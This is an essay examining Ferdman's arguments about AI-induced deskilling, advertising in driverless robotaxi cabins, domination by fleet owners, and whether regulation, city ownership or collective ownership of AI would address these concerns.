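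The line between forming and following a plan is less clear than this suggests. Someone who asks an assistant for three ways to repair a friendship, rejects two and rewrites the third has done a fair amount of planning. People have also always taken advice. Ferdman replies that asking a friend deepens the friendship, and that a good mentor knows when to step back, while an assistant is always available and keeps offering more help. She accepts that using one for a daily schedule or as a sounding board does no harm in itself. She worries about dependence across most of life, and suggests that designers build assistants that limit their own use, make unexpected suggestions and teach people to plan without them.

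### What the deskilling studies found

Ferdman's evidence includes a colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

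A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 with it and 27.2 afterwards, and neither change was statistically significant. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and fell to 36.3 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final share was about the same as before AI.

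The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial has weaknesses too. For the less experienced group, about seventeen months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a decline. Some doctors in that group also did very few procedures in the last phase.

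Ferdman also cites *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers that collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. Workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. These reports describe how hard people felt they were thinking at the time, and a worker who saves effort on a routine email may still be able to write one unaided.

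Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments closest to Ferdman's concern with the will, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant for a set of problems. Then they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

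| Final three problems | Solved: had AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The middle row is the more reliable of the two fraction results because that experiment used a pretest. In the first experiment, the researchers may have kept more weak participants in the AI group, because the assistant helped them pass the test for inclusion. With that problem fixed, the gap in solving shrank and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the experiment with the pretest, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, against 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. This fits Ferdman's proposal for assistants that hold back, although participants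 chose how to use the AI.

Skipping a problem is also a rough measure of willpower. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing their helper. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or builds up.

Other recent experiments have had mixed results. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that those who worked more independently gained more ability. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that found no sign of harm after the AI was removed, and modest gains for less educated participants. But participants answered follow-up questions about the task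 they had just completed, so they could draw on what the AI had helped them understand. Liu and colleagues set new problems, which is a harder test of what people can do alone.

Together, these studies make it likely that relying on AI for answers can weaken performance in the short run, at least on some tasks. They are much weaker evidence that it weakens people's capacities. Ferdman distinguishes the two, and says that losing a particular skill, such as basket-weaving or coding, may be harmless if people develop others. A doctor who gets worse at spotting polyps has lost a skill that matters to her patients, but her capacity to know may be as good as ever. To show that a capacity had declined, researchers would have to find people getting worse across many activities over years without making up for it elsewhere.

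None of the studies compares different owners or business models. The assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments carried no advertising and made no money from keeping people's attention. It gave people the answer when they asked. If that alone makes people give up sooner, a city that put the same assistant in its own driverless cars could do passengers the same harm as a company would.

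## Regulation, domination and public ownership

Ferdman expects companies to sell subscriptions that switch off personalised targeting on the screens in the cabin. These could help passengers avoid any harm from the screens, but she argues that they may create injustice because not everyone will be able to afford them.

### Paying to avoid targeting

The same is true of everything that has a price. Only some train passengers can afford first class, yet few people think its wider seats are unjust. Anyone who objects to the subscription but not to first class has to explain how the two differ.

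One possible difference is that the first-class passenger pays for something extra, while the subscriber pays to remove something the company added. But the company could equally call the version with targeted advertisements a discount, and that description would be accurate for a passenger who doesn't mind them.

Sellers sometimes have a reason to make the cheaper version worse than it needs to be. The nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit observed that railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third, and that the cost of a roof mattered little. A fleet owner who sold quiet rides would have a similar reason to make the screens in its standard rides more intrusive, because few passengers would pay to avoid a mild nuisance.

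A better test is how much the poorer passenger loses. The law makes carmakers fit seat belts even in their cheapest cars, but lets them charge extra for leather seats. Protection from targeted content is more like a seat belt if the content weakens people's will and other capacities, as Ferdman thinks, and more like leather seats if the content is only annoying. The argument about injustice therefore depends on the argument about well-being, for which there is still little evidence.

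The price matters too. At the television rates used earlier, a twenty-minute ride earns about 20 cents from advertising, so a commuter who takes forty rides a month brings in about $8. She already pays about $560 in fares, at nearly $14 a ride, so she could probably afford another $8. The company would lose less than that if it replaced targeted advertisements with ordinary ones. But it might charge far more than it lost, because the passengers most willing to pay for quiet may also be the ones advertisers value most. The inequality would become serious if robotaxis displaced buses and people with little money had to ride in them.

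Banning targeted advertising would protect everyone, but poorer passengers would lose any discount the ads paid for. Regulators could instead require companies to leave targeting off until a passenger turns it on, and to charge the same fare either way. Fares might then rise by a few cents for everyone.

### An owner who does no harm

Ferdman concluded in 2020 that it was time for regulation to anticipate and correct the externalities, but she named no particular measures in the abstract. In her 2022 paper, she asks policymakers to keep the benefits of automated vehicles while preventing the monotonous surroundings she fears. Both conclusions are based on harm, but people can also object to a fleet owner who harms nobody.

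Suppose the owner of a city's only driverless fleet sends every passenger home by the quickest route and leaves the screens blank. The owner could change both at any time without asking anyone, but never does. The externality argument gives no reason to object, because nobody is delayed or distracted.

Republican political theorists (unrelated to the American party), of whom Philip Pettit is the best known, do find fault. They say that a person is dominated when she lives under another's uncontrolled power, even if the other never uses it. Their usual example is a slave whose master is kind. The slave is still unfree because his good treatment depends on the master's will. A fleet owner has far less power over a passenger, but the passenger also depends on the owner's continued goodwill, which a new chief executive or a bad financial year could end.

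Waymo's "no plans" statement about cabin footage shows the difference between concern about harm and concern about domination. It may reassure a passenger who worries about harm, but one who worries about domination will notice that it describes the company's present intentions and gives her no way to hold the company to them.

Critics of the republican view reply that the worry is really about the chance of future harm. They ask what the passenger has lost if the owner is certain never to change the routes. A republican can answer that the passenger has lost the standing to object. She has to hope that the owner stays considerate, whereas a passenger with enforceable rights can insist on it. People who care only about how rides turn out will find this answer weak, but it is more persuasive where the owner's decisions affect large parts of a person's life.

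Whether a fleet's owner dominates its passengers also depends largely on whether they can leave. A café owner's power to double the price of coffee isn't considered domination, because customers can go to another café nearby. A San Francisco passenger who can switch to Uber has a similar choice, but a blind man who lives far from a bus route and relies on the only affordable fleet has no practical alternative.

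The argument also applies to AI developers. A company that runs a popular assistant can change how it answers, what it recommends and what it remembers, and its users may learn of the change only when they notice different advice. Someone who has let the assistant organise her work, money and friendships for years would find it much harder to stop using it than an occasional user would. The dependence Ferdman fears as a threat to human capacities would therefore also increase the developer's power over such a user.

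Ferdman hardly discusses domination in her work on vehicles. In one clause of the 2022 paper, she says society should ensure that "harmful power relations" between providers and passengers do not emerge, citing Jannusch and colleagues, who write about surveillance in automated vehicles. Since she specifies "harmful" relations, it is unclear whether she would object to the considerate owner.

Legitimacy is also a separate matter. A power is legitimate if it can be justified to the people subject to it. Suppose the considerate owner accepts outside audits and a passengers' appeal board, which removes much of the domination. If the owner won exclusive use of the city's pick-up bays in a secret deal with the mayor, residents could still object that nobody had justified the arrangement to them. Legitimate power can also be used badly, since an elected transport authority might have the right to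 set the routes but choose poor ones.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, philosophers usually apply this demand to coercion, because coercion is characteristic of political life. Selling someone a ride does not coerce her, but an exclusive licence involves coercion because the state uses the law to keep rivals out. The government that granted the licence is therefore the first that has to justify it.

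### Public reason and common goods

Ferdman addresses legitimacy directly in her recent work on AI. In *AI, Deskilling, and the Prospects for Public Reason* (2025; abstract on PhilPeople), she argues that using AI in policy debates might threaten public reason, which she describes as a standard of mutual justification among citizens who disagree. For example, a council might ask residents whether to allow driverless fleets in bus lanes. If most residents let an assistant write their replies, the council would receive hundreds of fluent arguments that their senders might be unable to defend at a public meeting.

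*The Harm of Social Media to Public Reason* (2024) makes a similar case about echo chambers, and recommends that citizens learn to adjust their principles and judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Personalised news in a robotaxi could add to the problem, since two neighbours riding home might see quite different accounts of the bus-lane dispute.

Ferdman's concern for public reason fits awkwardly with her perfectionism. Her 2025 paper on deskilling concludes that people owe it to each other to secure surroundings in which everyone can develop their capacities. This includes providing public goods such as libraries, community centres and good public spaces, and it requires attending to institutions and governance as well as design. Ferdman also calls for a political morality that "regulates against" AI environments hostile to human capacities in *AI, human-capacity habituation,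 and the deskilling problem*.

Such policies need laws and taxes, which are coercive. A citizen who enjoys watching videos on the way home and thinks a pleasant life is a good one could ask why the law should favour Ferdman's view of the good life over her own.

Ferdman gives part of an answer in the 2022 paper, drawing on Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues, who argue that the political community as a whole should set the aims of governing automated vehicles. She offers the conditions for well-being as one such aim, to be balanced against others. A strict defender of public reason would not accept this, because on that view a reason that depends on a disputed theory of the good life should carry no weight at all.

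Ferdman could avoid some of the difficulty by relying on reasons that most citizens already share. People don't have to be perfectionists to object when a company sends them on a slow route for its own benefit or sells records of where they go. She could also argue that democracy depends on citizens being able to think and judge, whatever they believe about the good life. That argument would justify protecting some capacities, but it would be hard to extend to creativity or physical skill.

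In the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Common Goods*, forthcoming as a paper in *Topoi*, Ferdman (2025) argues that AI should have no role in high-stakes moral and political decisions. She relies on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that people can work out what is good for them only as members of families, workplaces and communities, and that their own good partly consists of goods they hold in common. She argues that AI cannot take part in reflective deliberation about those goods, so it cannot be a moral agent or even a moral adviser.

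Ferdman also warns that shared knowledge suffers when people pursue it for money, fame, power or "dopamine", motives that she thinks now dominate social media and AI training. She calls this a tragedy of the epistemic commons, by analogy with a shared pasture that its users ruin. She fears that AI-generated knowledge will make people more distant from each other and less trusting, and so less able to live a common life in which they could reason together.

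Even if AI cannot deliberate, it may still help people who do. A council could use it to estimate how closing a street would affect traffic, then decide for itself whether to close the street. Ferdman's argument is stronger against letting an AI system make such decisions than against consulting one.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) draws a similar line. It opposes using large language models in formal democratic decisions but sees good uses for them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and form civic groups. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) is more hopeful, although it shares Ferdman's concern about over-reliance and warns that AI could manufacture agreement through persuasion. Its safeguards are close to what Ferdman wants from personal assistants, and include offering several options instead of one recommendation, making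 AI help optional, and adding enough friction to keep people engaged.

A driverless fleet raises the same question less obviously. When one system directs thousands of cars, its settings affect which streets carry through traffic and which neighbourhoods wait longest for a ride. Those settings are political choices even if an engineer made them to cut waiting times. In Ferdman's view, people who can deliberate with residents should set the priorities, and the software should only carry them out.

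### Does it matter who owns the fleet?

A comparison of four hypothetical fleets with identical single-rider cars can separate the effects of ownership from those of selling riders' attention. A company owns two fleets and a city owns the other two. In each pair, one fleet relies on fares alone and the other on fares and advertising. All four charge a fixed price agreed before the ride.

| Problem | Company, advertising | Company, fares only | City, advertising | City, fares only |
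|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to prolong rides for attention | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Distraction by content that earns money | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Unequal access to an opt-out | If the company sells one | No | If the city sells one | No |
| Still, solitary cabin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncontrolled power over passengers | Unless outsiders can check it | Unless outsiders can check it | Unless citizens can check it | Unless citizens can check it |

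The first three problems depend on how the fleet earns its money. Cities have long sold advertising on buses and in stations, and a transport authority short of money could be as tempted as a company to sell it on cabin screens. The cabin itself would change only if the operator used shared vehicles or the city made it easier to walk and cycle.

Ownership still matters because it affects how a service may change. A company that earns its money from fares today could start selling advertisements next year, or an advertising company could buy it. Its directors answer to shareholders, who would gain from the change. A city has some reason for restraint because many of the voters who elect its leaders would see the advertisements, although few people choose a mayor based on what robotaxis show on their screens.

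Ferdman's argument therefore works better against fleets whose owners stand to profit from selling attention than against corporate ownership in general. The domination argument is broader because it also applies to companies that make their money from fares. But it is an argument against uncontrolled power, and a private owner can be subject to control when a public owner is not.

### Regulating the companies

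The least disruptive way to control a private fleet is to regulate it. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) discuss safety and service regulation separately, then turn to curbing externalities, including pollution, which they consider together with people's choice between modes of transport. That choice affects externalities because a robotaxi that replaces a bus trip adds a car to the road, while one that replaces a drive in a private car may add only the empty miles between passengers.

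Two modest rules could work together to discourage detours, because requiring fares to be fixed in advance would allow a much smaller road charge to cancel the company's gain. In the worked example of a ten-minute detour, with a fixed fare and an otherwise idle car, the company gained 50 cents, and a road charge of 5 cents a minute would cancel that gain. If the company charged passengers by the minute, it would gain $3.50, and the road charge would have to be 35 cents a minute. If the road charge also covered empty driving, it would discourage a larger source of traffic than detours.

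Neither rule would protect a passenger's attention. Regulators could do that by requiring an off switch for every screen and a free way to refuse targeting. They could also make companies record each route and the alternatives available at the time, and let independent researchers examine the records.

Regulation can reduce domination as well as harm. If the considerate owner had to give public notice of any change to its routing policy, justify the change to a regulator and face appeals from passengers, its good behaviour would no longer depend only on its goodwill. The passengers would have some control over the company without owning any of it.

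The main weakness of this approach is that the regulator depends on the company, which has the data and most of the engineers who understand the software. The company can also change that software faster than an agency can write rules, and it can threaten to leave once a city depends on the fleet. Regulators have the most bargaining power before that point, when they can still make permits conditional on access to data. This supports Ferdman's case for acting early.

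### Public fleets

Ferdman's abstract goes no further than regulation, but her later work contains arguments that could support a more public system. In the 2022 paper, she cites Sparrow and Howard's concern that large mobility companies would increasingly control road space once open to anyone with a car, though that space was never equally open to people without cars. Her stronger argument concerns the loss of places where strangers meet. A city could preserve some of these places by running automated buses and shuttles where a company might prefer single-rider cars. It could also keep running a route that loses money if the people along it have no other way to travel.

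The most serious objection is that a public owner can dominate too. A government that ran every car in a city would know where each resident went, and could stop cars from taking people to a demonstration or refuse rides to its critics. It would also regulate its own service. Residents can sometimes leave a bad company for a rival, but they would have to move out of the city to escape a bad city monopoly. Elections offer some protection, though little to an unpopular minority. A public fleet would need limits on the data it keeps, an independent regulator, courts willing to enforce those limits and the regulator's independence, and preferably some competition.

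Money is also a problem, since the equipment for a thousand robotaxis could cost as much as $100 million. A city would probably have to license the driving software from one of the few companies that have it. The city would then own the cars, but the supplier would control how they drove and perhaps how much data they collected, so private companies would keep much of their power.

A city can also control a service without owning it. Private companies run most of London's buses under contract, while Transport for London, a public body, sets the routes and fares. A similar contract for driverless cars could forbid targeted advertising and give the city the trip records. The city would still have to write the contract well and be able to replace a company that broke it.

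### Collective ownership of AI

Some people would extend the case for public ownership to AI itself. They might propose a state laboratory, a user-owned cooperative, or a public fund that holds shares in private developers. They would argue that a few companies are making decisions that affect almost everyone, and that the people affected should share the profits and the control.

These proposals differ in how much control they give citizens. A fund that held 20 per cent of a developer and paid every citizen a dividend would share the profits, but a citizen with one vote among millions would have no more say over how the assistant answered her. The dividend would also give her a small financial interest in keeping other users hooked. A cooperative would give its members more control, if enough of them took part. A state laboratory would give control to the government, including over what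 an assistant used by the whole country tells people about that government. This risk is the strongest objection to collective ownership, and it is more serious for AI than for cars because an assistant can influence what people believe.

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, observes that nearly everyone agrees AI should serve the common good, but not on what that means. Drawing on the republican tradition, he criticises a tendency to deny that the question is political and to leave it to experts. A change of owner would not solve this problem, because the managers of a publicly owned developer could also decide what the public needed without asking. Ferdman's argument about common goods supports a similar conclusion, since she holds that people have to work out together what they want from AI and that no owner can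 do it for them.
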